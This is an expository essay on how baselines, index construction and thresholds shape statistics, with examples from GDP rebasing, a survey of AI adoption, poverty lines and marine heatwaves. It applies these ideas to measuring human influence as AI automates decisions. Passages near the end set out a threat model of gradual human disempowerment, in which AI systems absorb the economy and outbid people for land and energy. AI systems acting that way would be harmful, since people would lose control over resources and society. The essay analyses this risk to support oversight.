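If $P$ is a Fisher index, this returns to exactly 1 in the detergent example once prices and sales are back to normal.

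Each new month of data changes the results for earlier months, but many statistical offices don't revise published inflation figures. They can calculate the index over a moving window and splice each window to the previous one, but Fox and colleagues found that this brings some of the drift back. The drift was worst in categories where products came and went fastest. A fixed base would avoid both problems, but it would compare only the few products that had lasted.

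### Nigeria's larger economy

New sources and definitions can change an index much more than new weights do. In July 2025, Nigeria moved the base year of its gross domestic product (GDP) from 2010 to 2019. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* reports that this raised estimated GDP by 41.7% for 2019 and 35.4% for 2024. A 2014 change of base year, from 1990 to 2010, had raised GDP by 59.7%, according to Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria's GDP climbs to $243 billion after rebasing*.

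The bureau's estimate rose without any increase in what Nigerians produced. It had new censuses of farms and businesses, had changed some of its methods, and now counted activities it had previously missed or only partly covered, including digital services, small refineries and domestic work.

Press coverage can easily present a revision as growth. Arise News' *Nigeria's GDP Rebased to N205trn, Reflecting 41.7% Increase Since 2014* states that GDP rose from 80 trillion naira to 205 trillion, an increase of 41.7%. A rise from 80 trillion to 205 trillion would be an increase of 156%, and the 41.7% is the difference between two estimates for the same year.

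The revision lowered GDP growth as measured before adjustment for inflation. The new figures imply that GDP grew by 78% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 87% under the old figures, which are inferred from the size of the revisions. The growth rate fell because the bureau raised its 2019 figure by a larger percentage than its 2024 figure.

The revision also lowered oil's share of 2019 GDP from 8.60% to 5.85%. The estimated value of oil and gas production fell by only about 4%, so most of the change came from the higher estimate of total GDP.

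This matters for one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, AI's share of national income. Suppose a government treats 10% as a warning level, and the share reaches it. If statisticians then find 41.7% more income, none of it from AI, the share falls to 7.1%, below the warning level. The government would have to recalculate its threshold and past values on the new basis, or it might mistake the revision for a real decline in AI's share.

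Annual chain-linking would not have prevented most of this. According to the IMF manual, updating weights every year avoids the large revisions that come from reweighting every five or ten years, but chained series still change when comprehensive new data arrive or accounting rules change.

### Splicing a survey of AI use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. In November 2025, it changed the definition of AI use in this survey. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original question covered AI used "in producing goods or services". The new one covers AI used in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its advertisements now counts as an AI user.

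The share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. The first figure under the new wording was 17.3% according to the same group, and 18% according to the payments company Ramp. Someone who joined the two series would conclude that AI use had grown by as much as 80% in about two months.

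Very little of the jump from 10% to 18% can be real growth. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* estimates that use, as measured with the old wording, had recently been growing by 4.4 percentage points a year, or about 0.7 points in two months. If that growth continued, the new wording accounts for roughly nine tenths of the jump.

By July 2026 the new series had reached about 22%. To express this on the old basis, the simplest splice multiplies it by the ratio of the two series at the join:

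$$22\% \times \frac{10}{18} \approx 12\%.$$

This assumes that nothing really changed between the last old figure and the first new one, and that firms using AI in production have remained five ninths of all firms that use it.

Statisticians would normally check the first assumption against an overlap between the old and new questions, but this survey has none. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* records that a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025. The new question began on 17 November.

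A splice could instead assume that the difference between the two series has stayed at 8 points. This would be right if all the growth since November came from firms that use AI in production.

| What stayed constant after the join | No real growth during the gap | Growth of 0.7 points during the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the old measure to the new | 12.2% | 13.1% |
| Difference between the two | 14.0% | 14.7% |

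The estimates run from about 12% to 15%, and that range may be too narrow. If every firm that started using AI after November used it only for office work, the old measure would still be close to 10%. If many firms that already used AI for office work extended it to production, the old measure could have risen above 15% without changing the new one.

The Census Bureau had a good reason to broaden the question, since firms use AI for much more than making their products. But it could have split the sample between the two wordings for a few months to measure the ratio between their results at the changeover. Without that ratio, it is probably most honest to show the two wordings as separate series with a visible break, as Poleg's chart of the survey does.

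### When an automated task leaves the basket

An index of human influence would need a basket too. Suppose a bank lists ten kinds of decision, such as approving mortgages and freezing suspicious accounts, and gives each an equal weight. In 2026, staff can change the outcome of every decision. Each year after that, software takes over one kind completely. With a fixed basket, the index falls 10 points a year, from 100 in 2026 to 10 in 2035.

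Now suppose the bank compiles the index by asking staff about the decisions they handle, and links each year to the last as a price statistician would. Let $h_{i,t}$ be people's influence over decision $i$ in year $t$, $w_i$ its weight and $S_t$ the set of decisions that staff still handle. The index changes each year by

$$\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S_t}w_i h_{i,t}}{\sum_{i\in S_t}w_i h_{i,t-1}}.$$

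Influence over the remaining decisions doesn't change, so this ratio is 1 every year. The index is still 100 in 2035, when staff control only one of the ten kinds of decision. In 2036 the software takes over that kind too, and the index ends because there is nobody left to ask.

Dropping items that have disappeared is often reasonable in a price index, because a product that shops no longer sell has no current price to compare with the old one. Even there, missing matches are difficult for statisticians to handle, and Diewert's *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (2025) covers the problem alongside chain drift. But a decision does not disappear when it is automated. The bank still approves mortgages, and people's influence over those approvals can be recorded as zero. Dropping such decisions from an index of human influence would be the same mistake as measuring a hospital's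 success by the average health of its surviving patients.

The bank might not notice that it had dropped anything. Job descriptions and staff surveys cover what employees do, so a task can disappear from these records as soon as software takes it over.

Keeping every decision on the list isn't enough if the weights depend on human work. Suppose there are only two kinds of decision, each taking 50 hours of staff time a week, and software takes over one of them. A Laspeyres index of influence, which uses the original hours as weights, falls from 100 to 50. A Paasche index, which uses current hours, stays at 100 because the automated decision takes no staff time and so has zero weight. The Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, is about 71. This is a sensible compromise for prices, where both baskets are legitimate, but here it averages a reasonable answer with a wrong one. Weighting decisions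 by the number of customers affected or the money at stake would avoid this problem.

New decisions raise the opposite problem. When the bank in an earlier example launched 1,000 automatic overdrafts, the share of decisions that a person could have changed fell from 90% to 45%. If the bank linked the overdrafts into a chained index, it would measure the old basket at 90% and the new one at 45% on the same date, then double the new series to match the old, so the index would show no fall. A splice treats any difference at the join as a difference in definition, so no number of new services that rely on AI from the start would lower the index.

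Chain drift could also affect the index. In a hypothetical case, the bank's staff at first decide all of its 10,000 small loans and 10,000 mortgages a year. The bank then lets software decide half of the small loans and, because this is cheaper, makes 30,000 of them. After a serious fault, it returns all the decisions to staff. A chained Laspeyres index, weighted by the number of decisions, would fall from 1 to 0.75 and then rise by a factor of 1.6, to 1.2. Human influence would appear to be 20% higher than before the bank bought the software.

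A fixed basket avoids these errors but will become less relevant, as the household purchases did within eight years. The bank could publish both a fixed series and an updated one, and record why each decision left the updated basket. If the bank stopped accepting cheques, the decision whether to clear them would no longer exist, and the bank could reasonably remove it from both series. If software now clears the cheques, the decision should stay in both.

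## Should a threshold rise and fall with society, as relative poverty lines do?

A threshold can go out of date, as a shopping basket can. A poverty line based on what a family needed in 1800, and adjusted only for prices since then, would leave out electricity, and hardly anyone in a rich country would fall below it today. But a government that raises the line whenever incomes rise must also decide whether to lower it when incomes fall. Researchers have argued about this since the 1950s, and anyone who sets a threshold for human influence will face the same decision.

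### Building an absolute line

An absolute poverty line is meant to have the same purchasing power at every date. The official American line was originally based on the cost of food. In 1963 the Social Security Administration asked one of its researchers, Mollie Orshansky, to report on child poverty. She started from the economy food plan, the cheapest of four developed by the Department of Agriculture (Fisher 1997, *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds*). A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she multiplied the cost of the plan by three (Oregon Center for Public Policy, *How we measure poverty*). The plan cost $1,033 a year, according to the radio programme Marketplace (2014), which gives a poverty line of about $3,100.

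Suppose families later spend only a sixth of their income on food. Someone repeating Orshansky's calculation would multiply by six instead of three, and the line would double relative to the price of food. A government that only adjusts the 1963 line for inflation is still using the spending pattern of 1955.

The World Bank bases its international poverty line on the national lines of poor countries. In 1990, researchers converted national lines into a common currency using purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates that adjust for price differences between countries. In six very poor countries, the line came to about $1 a day. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) applies a similar method to 23 low-income countries. The median line was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04 a day, which the Bank rounded to $3.00, replacing the previous international line of $2.15.

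New price data account for about $0.35 of the increase. The other $0.50 came largely from poor countries raising their national lines. The Bank says they did so because better surveys had found consumption that earlier ones missed, such as food eaten outside the home, and not because the countries had become richer.

The update, which also brought in new survey data, raised the estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, without any change in how people lived. The Bank recalculated the whole series back to 1990, so the revision doesn't look like a sudden rise in poverty. Progress since 1990 even appears faster, with 1.5 billion people escaping extreme poverty instead of 1.3 billion.

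The Bank also has a line for upper-middle-income countries, which it raised from $6.85 to $8.30. It says its new lines for middle-income countries partly reflect rising standards of what it means to be poor. A line can therefore stay fixed between updates and still rise with incomes over several decades.

### Building a relative line

Most rich countries set the poverty line at a constant share of current mean or median income, usually 40% to 60%. The economists Ravallion and Chen call such lines "strongly relative" in *Weakly Relative Poverty*.

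Suppose the median household income is 30,000 and the poverty line is 60% of that, or 18,000. A recession cuts the median to 24,000, so the line falls to 14,400. A household whose income drops from 16,000 to 15,000 in the recession therefore stops counting as poor. If the line were 50% of the median, it would fall from 15,000 to 12,000, and the household would not count as poor before or after the recession.

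An anchored line is the relative line from one year, adjusted afterwards only for inflation. If prices stay the same, a line anchored before the recession remains at 18,000, and the household still counts as poor. A neighbour whose income has fallen from 20,000 to 17,000 now counts as poor too, though the current 60% line would not have included them at either income.

A relative poverty line compares each household with its contemporaries, so if everyone's income halved overnight, the relative poverty rate wouldn't change, even on the first day. A rolling baseline also moves over time, but it compares the present with recent years, so it would show the drop for at least a few years.

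Supporters of relative lines argue that what people need depends on the society they live in. A Century Foundation report urged the United States to adopt a relative measure, arguing in part that such measures are more strongly associated with health and well-being. That is a good reason to care about how people compare with others, but it doesn't settle whether the line should fall in a slump, since people can be in worse health than their neighbours while everyone's health is declining.

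### Poverty in post-war Britain

Amartya Sen's *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) gives British figures that show how much measured poverty depends on the choice of threshold. Seebohm Rowntree surveyed York in 1936 and again, with a co-author, in 1951. By the same standard in both years, the share of working-class people in poverty fell from 31% to less than 3%. Later researchers used the official benefit scale as their poverty line, and the government raised this scale faster than average incomes grew, doubling it in real terms between 1948 and 1975. Wilfred Beckerman and Stephen Clark estimated that the number of people below it rose by about 59% between 1961–63 and 1974–76.

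These figures show opposite trends, but they cover different years, and York is only one city. The rise of 59% also has other causes, including a growing number of pensioners. Ravallion and Chen mention two cases in which the measures diverged over the same period. In Ireland, relative poverty rose even though the living standards of poor people improved. Poor people in New Zealand became worse off while relative poverty fell.

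Sen objects to using the benefit scale as a poverty line for another reason. If a government raises benefits, the line rises too, and more people count as poor. A government could therefore reduce measured poverty by cutting benefits.

### Townsend and Sen

Rowntree's 1951 survey suggested that the welfare state had largely eliminated poverty. The sociologist Peter Townsend, then a young research assistant, rejected this conclusion and debated it with the survey's authors. According to The British Academy, people generally thought he had won. He later used a line 40% above the basic benefit scale, plus rent, and found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960.

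Townsend argued that there is no such thing as absolute need. Societies keep adding to what people require, through new products and new obligations to one another. A standard that changes only with prices does not reflect these additions. Lacking a better criterion, he suggested linking the standard to the average rise or fall in real incomes.

Sen welcomed the attack on Rowntree's standard but thought Townsend had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He objected that an absolute need can change over time. He also distinguished achieving less than other people from achieving too little as a result of falling behind them. Someone who can afford only one Cadillac a day when the neighbours buy two has less than they do, but is not poor.

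Sen's strongest example is the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, when starvation spread through much of the population. A purely relative measure of poverty could have missed this starvation, because such a measure depends on the gaps between people, which need not widen when everyone goes hungry. Sen suggests that relative measures seemed plausible in the 1960s because people assumed that incomes could only grow.

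His own answer is that poverty is absolute in capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be, but often relative in goods. He takes an example from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that even the poorest respectable person in England would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. People either can or can't appear in public without shame, but the goods they need to do so depend on what everyone else wears. Similarly, a child in Britain might have needed a television to follow lessons at school when a child in Tanzania did not, though both had the same need for education. Where most families own cars, bus services may be so poor that a family without a car can't get around, even though it could have in a poorer country.

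On this view, Townsend was right that a poverty line set in money should rise as a society grows richer. But the line shouldn't automatically fall in a crisis. Sen points out that the Dutch did not suddenly need less when their incomes collapsed.

Sen's distinction seems to answer Townsend's main argument without giving up the ability to detect a general decline. It doesn't produce a number, however, because someone still has to find out what it costs to take part in a given society without shame. Townsend (1985) published a rejoinder, *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty*, and Sen replied the same year.

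### Lines that move less than incomes

An anchored line detects a general decline but goes out of date. Ravallion and Chen looked for a line that would detect a decline and also stay current. They argue that a strongly relative line makes sense only if the cost of taking part in society is directly proportional to average income. The cost would then approach zero as a country gets poorer, which is implausible because even very poor people spend money on festivals and respectable clothes.

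They therefore propose that if all incomes fall by the same proportion, measured poverty must rise, and if all incomes rise by the same proportion, it must fall. They call this the weak relativity axiom. Their weakly relative line satisfies it by adding a fixed amount to the part that depends on a country's average consumption, $M$. In dollars a day at 2005 prices, the line is

$$Z = \max\left(1.25,\; 0.60 + \frac{M}{3}\right).$$

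If average consumption is $6 a day, the line is $2.60. If everyone's consumption then halves, the line falls to $1.60. A woman who used to live on $3.00 a day now lives on $1.50, so she counts as poor. She would not count as poor under a strongly relative line that also started at $2.60, because that line would have halved to $1.30.

Ravallion and Chen chose these numbers to fit the poverty lines of developing countries. Where average consumption was 10% higher, the national line was typically about 6% higher, though among the poorest countries the line hardly rose with consumption. They assume that a country's line should rise with its income over time in the same way as lines rise with income across countries. Governments often don't follow this pattern. China, for example, went more than twenty years without raising its line in real terms, while average income quadrupled. But in a later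 study of China, Chen and Ravallion found that after two revisions the official line had risen, though proportionally less than incomes, as the weakly relative approach would predict.

Half the population of the developing world was poor in 2005 by the weakly relative measure, and half of those people were also poor in absolute terms. The number of absolutely poor people fell between 1981 and 2005, but the number of people who were poor by the weakly relative measure rose.

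The World Bank's societal poverty line works in much the same way. Before the 2025 update, it was the higher of $2.15 a day and $1.15 plus half the country's median. The line was $6.15 in a country with a median of $10 and $2.15 in one with a median of $2. Half the median in the poorer country would have been $1, which is too little to live on. Oxfam's *We measure relative poverty in rich countries; absolute poverty in poor ones* makes the same criticism of applying Europe's relative lines to very poor countries.

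### Comparing people with one another

These poverty lines suggest several ways to set a threshold for human influence. The most obvious relative threshold would compare each person's say with the average person's. Suppose three customers of the bank that is automating more of its loan decisions each have a score, which is the number of wrong decisions out of every 100 that she could get the bank to correct.

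| | Ana | Beth | Carla | Average | 60% of average | Customers below that line | Customers below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone loses half | 40 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| The strongest lose most | 28 | 28 | 16 | 24 | 14.4 | 0 | 3 |

When everyone loses half her influence, the relative measure doesn't change. The same is true of any loss that everyone shares in proportion. If $h_i$ is one person's influence, $n$ is the number of people and everyone keeps a fraction $c$ of what she had, then

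$$\frac{c\,h_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j c\,h_j}=\frac{h_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_j}.$$

The fraction cancels out, whether people keep half their influence or a thousandth. In the last row, all three customers have lost influence, yet by the relative measure the bank appears to have solved the problem.

A weakly relative line might not help much. If it were 10 points plus 40% of the average, it would also start at 30 and fall to 20 when everyone lost half. Beth would still be above it. Only Carla's shortfall would reflect the loss, growing from a third of the line to half of it. The anchored threshold of 30 shows the loss in both cases.

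Comparing people with one another still helps detect a different danger, in which AI concentrates power among a few people. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on this danger.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, but they use "relative" to compare people's influence with that of AI systems, not with that of other people.

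In relative disempowerment, people may prosper while having less and less influence over society. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, but people still benefit from investments or government payments. Public services improve and crime falls, while elections gradually matter less. The paper compares the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states.

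In absolute disempowerment, people also lose basic freedoms or the means to live. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or states might stop respecting their liberty.

People could lose relative power in an economy while an absolute measure of their power improved. Suppose people direct 90 units of spending out of 100, and years later they direct 200 out of 1,000. They control more than twice as much, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. Someone who tracked only one of these measures would miss either the fall in people's share or the rise in how much they could buy.

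Sen's distinction partly explains why people's share matters even if they have more of everything. Falling behind others can cause an absolute loss. A shareholder with 600 of a company's 1,000 votes can decide most questions. If the company issues another 9,000 votes to other investors, she still has 600 but can no longer carry a motion on her own. Similarly, people whose incomes have doubled may still lose a land auction to a buyer whose budget has grown a hundredfold. Kulveit and colleagues think a falling share would be an enormous loss even without such effects, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

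Sen's approach also suggests what to keep fixed, which for the bank's customers could be the ability to get a wrong decision corrected. In 2026 that might take a phone call to someone with authority. If software later makes decisions too complicated for a customer to follow, she may need a written explanation and her own AI system to challenge it, just as people now need lawyers in court. A threshold that required only a phone line would then be out of date, like a poverty line that left out electricity.

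How often customers should succeed depends on how much control is enough. The bank should not set that level by what its complaints department can currently manage, because it could then meet its standard by cutting staff. Using the benefit scale as a poverty line is a mistake for the same reason.

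## Why does climate policy use several baselines at once?

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries aimed to keep global warming "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but they didn't specify which years counted as pre-industrial. Climate policy also uses other baselines. Countries measure their emission cuts from years such as 1990 or 2005, weather services compare each month with recent decades, and oceanographers disagree about which past temperatures to use as the baseline for identifying marine heatwaves.

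### A limit without a date

The United Nations climate treaty of 1992 doesn't define "pre-industrial". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, used the average temperature of 1850–1900 as the starting point for its 2013 report. The final draft called this period pre-industrial, but governments had the term deleted before they approved the text, according to *Estimating Changes in Global Temperature Since the Preindustrial Period* (Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues, 2017).

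The IPCC uses 1850–1900 to approximate pre-industrial temperature because it is the earliest period with enough observations around the world to estimate global temperature. Industrialization was already under way by then. James Watt patented his improvement to the steam engine in 1769, and greenhouse gas concentrations began to rise about a century before 1850.

Hawkins and colleagues looked for a baseline period that made more physical sense. Ideally, it would come just before people began to change the climate noticeably, last most of a century and have ordinary levels of solar and volcanic activity. Large eruptions and a weak sun cooled the 1600s. After 1800 the sun weakened again, and several big volcanoes erupted, including Tambora in 1815. They therefore chose 1720–1800, although volcanic activity was slightly low in those years.

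Few people were measuring temperature in the 1700s, so Hawkins and colleagues had to estimate it. They worked out how global temperature since 1850 had responded to greenhouse gases, other human influences, the sun and volcanoes, then applied the same relationship back to 1765. They also scaled up long local records. The central England record covers only 0.005% of the Earth's surface, but over several decades it closely follows the global average. In three climate models, the warming between 1720–1800 and 1986–2005 ranged from 0.51°C to 1.04°C, so they left the models out of their overall estimate.

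Researchers concluded that 1720–1800 was about 0.05°C cooler than 1850–1900, a difference that was not statistically significant. The small difference is partly luck, because volcanic eruptions cooled the 1880s and 1890s and may have offset some of the early warming. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that the world warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, with a likely range from a cooling of 0.1°C to a warming of 0.3°C.

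A newer temperature record, GloSAT, reaches back to the 1780s. Morice (2025) and his co-authors built it from air temperatures over land and sea, whereas earlier global records used sea surface temperatures for the oceans. It still can't provide a precise pre-industrial average, because few early readings exist. The Climatic Research Unit's *GloSAT LATsdb* (2025), a collection of weather station data, has 43 stations with readings for 1781 and 8,271 for 1978. The extra decades also include the volcanic eruptions of the early 1800s, which cooled the climate, so a cool start to the record would not by itself show how much people had warmed the planet by 1850.

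### When does the world pass 1.5°C?

If the world warms by $r$ degrees a year, using a baseline that is $\delta$ degrees cooler makes the date of passing any limit $\delta/r$ years earlier. If warming continues at 0.25°C a decade, which is close to recent rates, replacing 1850–1900 with the 1720–1800 estimate would make the date two years earlier. The IPCC's central estimate for 1750 would make it four years earlier, and the upper end of its range twelve years earlier. The lower end would make it four years later.

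Such differences matter when warming is close to the limit. *New Data Extends Global Temperature Rise* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that the European Union's climate service expected 2023–2025 to be the first three-year period averaging more than 1.5°C above 1850–1900. Scientists usually judge whether the world has passed the Paris limit by an average over about twenty years, to smooth out natural variation, so a three-year average above 1.5°C would not mean that it had.

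Better estimates of past temperatures can also move the date when warming reaches 1.5°C, even if the baseline stays the same. Between its 2018 and 2021 reports, the IPCC raised its estimate of the warming from 1850–1900 to recent decades from 0.87°C to 0.94°C. This reduced the remaining distance to 1.5°C from 0.63°C to 0.56°C, a loss of almost three years at the same rate of warming. The revision did not change the recent climate, and researchers usually judge the impacts of further warming by comparison with recent decades, so the impacts that the IPCC had described at 1.5°C now corresponded to 1.57°C. Governments that wanted to avoid those impacts could have raised the limit slightly, and keeping it at 1.5°C in effect made it stricter.

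To avoid this problem, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that governments could restate the goal as a limit on warming above 1986–2005, when measurements were much better. Scientists could then say more precisely when the world would reach it. However, governments would have to agree on a new number, and some might use the negotiations to weaken the goal. A smaller number could also make it easier to forget how much warming had already happened.

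### Base years for emissions

Countries face a similar choice when they promise to cut emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units of greenhouse gas in 1990 and 120 in 2005. If it promises a 30% cut from 2005, it has to reach 84, which is only 16% below 1990. A neighbour that cut its emissions from 100 to 80 over the same period and made the same promise would have to reach 56, which is 44% below 1990. A later base year therefore favours the country that let its emissions grow. The European Union, whose emissions fell between 1990 and 2005, states its targets relative to 1990. The United States, whose emissions rose, used 2005 for its first pledge under the Paris Agreement.

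An early base year can also favour one party, as 1990 favoured Russia under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The Protocol required Russia to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 no higher than in 1990. But the Soviet economy had collapsed after 1990, and Russian emissions had fallen by about a third with hardly any climate policy. Russia ended the period with unused allowances for roughly 5 to 6 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, and the Protocol let countries sell them to one another. Critics called these allowances "hot air", because a buyer could emit more without Russia making any further cuts.

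Russia's emissions really had fallen, and most other countries used the same base year. Its generous target may also have been needed to secure an agreement, since the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia once the United States refused to ratify it. But negotiators in 1997 already knew how far Russian emissions had fallen, so they could see whom the base year would help. It is easier to choose a base year fairly before anyone knows whom it will help.

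### What thirty-year normals are good for

A farmer deciding what to plant will find the thirty-year normal, which currently covers 1991–2020, much more useful than the average temperature of 1850–1900.

A thirty-year baseline is a compromise between precision and recency. If yearly temperatures in a district typically vary by 1°C around their average, and the years are independent, a five-year average has a typical error of about 0.45°C and a thirty-year average about 0.18°C. A longer period would reduce the error further, but it would include more years from a climate that no longer exists.

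Even a thirty-year normal lags behind a warming climate, and each update changes what counts as unusual. Suppose the district warms steadily by 0.25°C a decade. The expected temperature in 2030 will be 0.61°C above the 1991–2020 normal. If the weather service then switches to the 2001–2030 normal, the expected temperature in 2031 will be only 0.39°C above normal, although it will be slightly higher than in 2030. Anyone who saw only these two figures might think the district had cooled.

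This does little harm if people use normals only for near-term planning, such as estimating next winter's heating demand, and measure long-term change from the fixed 1961–1990 period.

Drought researchers have a similar debate. *Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a proposal to choose the reference period according to its purpose. For farming, the period would cover the decades that the farming system was designed for. The choice can also affect who gets public money, because a small change in the definition of drought can greatly change relief spending.

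### When is the sea having a heatwave?

The disagreement over fixed and rolling baselines is clearest for marine heatwaves, which are periods of unusually warm water that can bleach corals, kill fish and close fisheries. *Marine Heatwaves in the Arabian Sea* (2026) gives the standard definition, which Alistair Hobday and his co-authors proposed in 2016. A marine heatwave occurs when the sea surface temperature stays above the 90th percentile for that place and time of year for at least five days in a row. Heatwaves separated by two days or less count as one.

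The 90th percentile is the temperature that 90% of days in the reference period did not exceed. With a fixed baseline, researchers take it from a past period, often 1982–2011, and leave it unchanged. By construction, about 10% of days in that period were above the threshold, but the share increases as the water warms. If temperatures follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the average rises by $\delta$, the share of days above the old threshold is

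$$1-\Phi\left(1.28-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The table uses illustrative standard deviations of 1°C for the sea and 4°C for the air over land, and ignores the five-day rule.

| Warming since the reference period | Days above the threshold, sea | Days above the threshold, land |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 10% | 10% |
| 1°C | 39% | 15% |
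| 2°C | 76% | 22% |
| 3°C | 96% | 30% |

A fixed baseline causes more trouble at sea because temperatures there vary less. According to Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, a marine heatwave is typically 1–2°C warmer than usual, compared with about 5°C for a heatwave on land. A few degrees of warming can therefore put the sea into a permanent heatwave. The number of heatwaves eventually falls as they merge, so someone who only counted them might think conditions were improving.

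Some seas may approach this state within decades. A study of 19 enclosed seas led by the oceanographer Matthias Gröger found some on course for more than 330 heatwave days a year, according to the fishing industry news service Saving Seafood (2026).

### The case for a moving baseline

Amaya and colleagues, members of a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) task force, think a heatwave should be an exceptional event, so they want to compare temperatures with a baseline that moves as the ocean warms.

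One example is the Gulf of Maine, off the north-eastern United States. According to an official report that used a fixed baseline, the Gulf was in a marine heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. But it had also been warming by more than 0.3°C a decade, and the 80% figure did not show how much of the heat was temporary. A fisheries manager could therefore have mistaken some of the long-term warming for a series of sudden bursts of heat.

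Temporary heat and lasting warming call for different remedies. A fishing fleet can stop work for a few weeks if the heat will pass, but otherwise it may need to catch other species or move to other grounds, with new permits and equipment. The effects on animals also differ. Squid and sardines have short lives and might adapt to gradual warming but not to a sudden shock, while some corals may recover from a brief shock but not from constant heat.

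Amaya and colleagues also worry that people will stop paying attention if reports describe the sea as extreme all the time. They present no evidence that this has happened with marine heatwaves, but it is plausible, given how quickly Twitter users stopped remarking on repeated cold weather.

### The case for a fixed one

In a reply, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up* (2023), Alex Sen Gupta and his co-authors argued that a moving baseline would hide the growing danger from climate change. If the threshold rises as fast as the water warms, the number of heatwaves stays about the same, and people could wrongly conclude that their effects will too, even though a coral that dies at 31°C will still die at that temperature once it becomes normal.

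Smith and colleagues also pointed out that damage from marine heatwaves has become more frequent and severe, as expected under the fixed definition. They cite mass deaths of marine animals, more coral bleaching and fishery closures, including the first closure of a snow crab fishery worth $150 million.

The growing damage is good evidence that total heat matters, but weaker evidence about how best to define a heatwave, because steady warming, short bursts of heat or both could be causing the increase. Amaya and colleagues also want scientists to report total heat, but under a different name.

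Redefining "marine heatwave" could still cause confusion. Smith and colleagues found that 96 of the first 100 Google Scholar results for "marine heatwaves" used only a fixed baseline. News reports that used to describe a steep rise in heatwaves would then describe little or no change, much as a new question wording interrupted the continuity of the American series on AI use. The public might think that scientists had changed their minds about the warming.

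The better choice for a species depends on how fast it can adapt. The time between generations ranges from hours for microbes to decades for whales. A moving baseline may suit a species that adapts within a few years, but a fixed one is better for a species that hardly adapts at all. Scientists often don't know how fast a species can adapt, and Smith and colleagues consider a fixed baseline the more cautious choice in that case.

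### Problems with removing the trend

Moving baselines also have technical problems. One method compares each year with the thirty years before it. Satellite records of sea temperature began in the early 1980s, so this method can't use them to identify heatwaves before 2012. It also doesn't remove all the warming, because the average of the past thirty years lags behind the present. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, the share of heatwave days rose from about 15% to 20% by 2100, although temperature variability around the trend had not changed.

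This method can also hide a change in variability. If temperatures begin to swing more widely, heatwaves become more intense, but the 90th percentile rises too, so the share of days above it hardly increases.

Another method, detrending, estimates the long-term warming and subtracts it before looking for heatwaves. In the same simulations, subtracting the true trend kept the share at 10%, but subtracting a straight line from warming that had followed a curve produced false changes in heatwaves. With real data nobody knows the true trend, and a flexible curve may remove natural cycles along with the warming. Choosing how to estimate the trend is therefore another way of choosing a baseline, but it is less visible to readers.

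In 2018, Hobday and his co-authors proposed a different remedy, which keeps the fixed baseline and adds higher categories, with thresholds at multiples of the distance between the average and the 90th percentile. In the example, 2°C of warming puts 76% of days above the first threshold but only 29% above the second, which is twice as far from the old average. NOAA's coral monitoring service has similarly added three levels to its alerts. Keeping the baseline fixed makes new records comparable with old ones, although enough warming would eventually make the higher categories common too.

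### Reporting both

Amaya and colleagues proposed using "long-term temperature trends" for the slow warming, "marine heatwave" for a temporary departure from it, and "total heat exposure" for the two together. They compared this to coastal flooding, where the water's height depends on both gradual sea level rise and the latest storm surge.

NOAA's reports on the north-eastern United States have adopted much of this proposal. NOAA's *Marine Heatwave Events* explains that the reports now detrend temperatures, so that heatwaves no longer take up most of the year. NOAA's *2025 Observation Synthesis* reports no marine heatwaves in the Gulf of Maine that year. Comparing this with the figure of more than 80% for 2021 would greatly overstate the improvement, because the definition changed in between. Some of the difference could still be real, since sea temperatures vary from year to year.

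Publishing both results for the same date avoids this mistake. According to the NOAA Physical Sciences Laboratory's *Marine Heatwaves*, 42% of the global ocean was in a heatwave in October 2026, or 30% with the long-term warming removed. Both figures were the highest for any month since 1991, so the ocean was exceptionally hot even against a baseline that allowed for the warming. This happened during a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years.

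Comparing the two figures can also show how much of the heat comes from the warming trend. In the eastern tropical Pacific, the laboratory's forecasts for the winter put the chance of a heatwave above 90% whether or not the trend was included. In the central Mediterranean, the chance in January was 50–70% with the trend but only 10–40% without it. A fishing community in the Mediterranean therefore has more reason to plan for lasting change than one in the eastern tropical Pacific.

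Smith and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which events should be called heatwaves, but they agreed that researchers should state their baseline and explain how it affects the results. They also recommend that studies with a fixed baseline consider reporting a moving one too. This seems the right solution, provided that the figure from each baseline has a clear use. Otherwise, officials could publicise whichever figure looked better that year.

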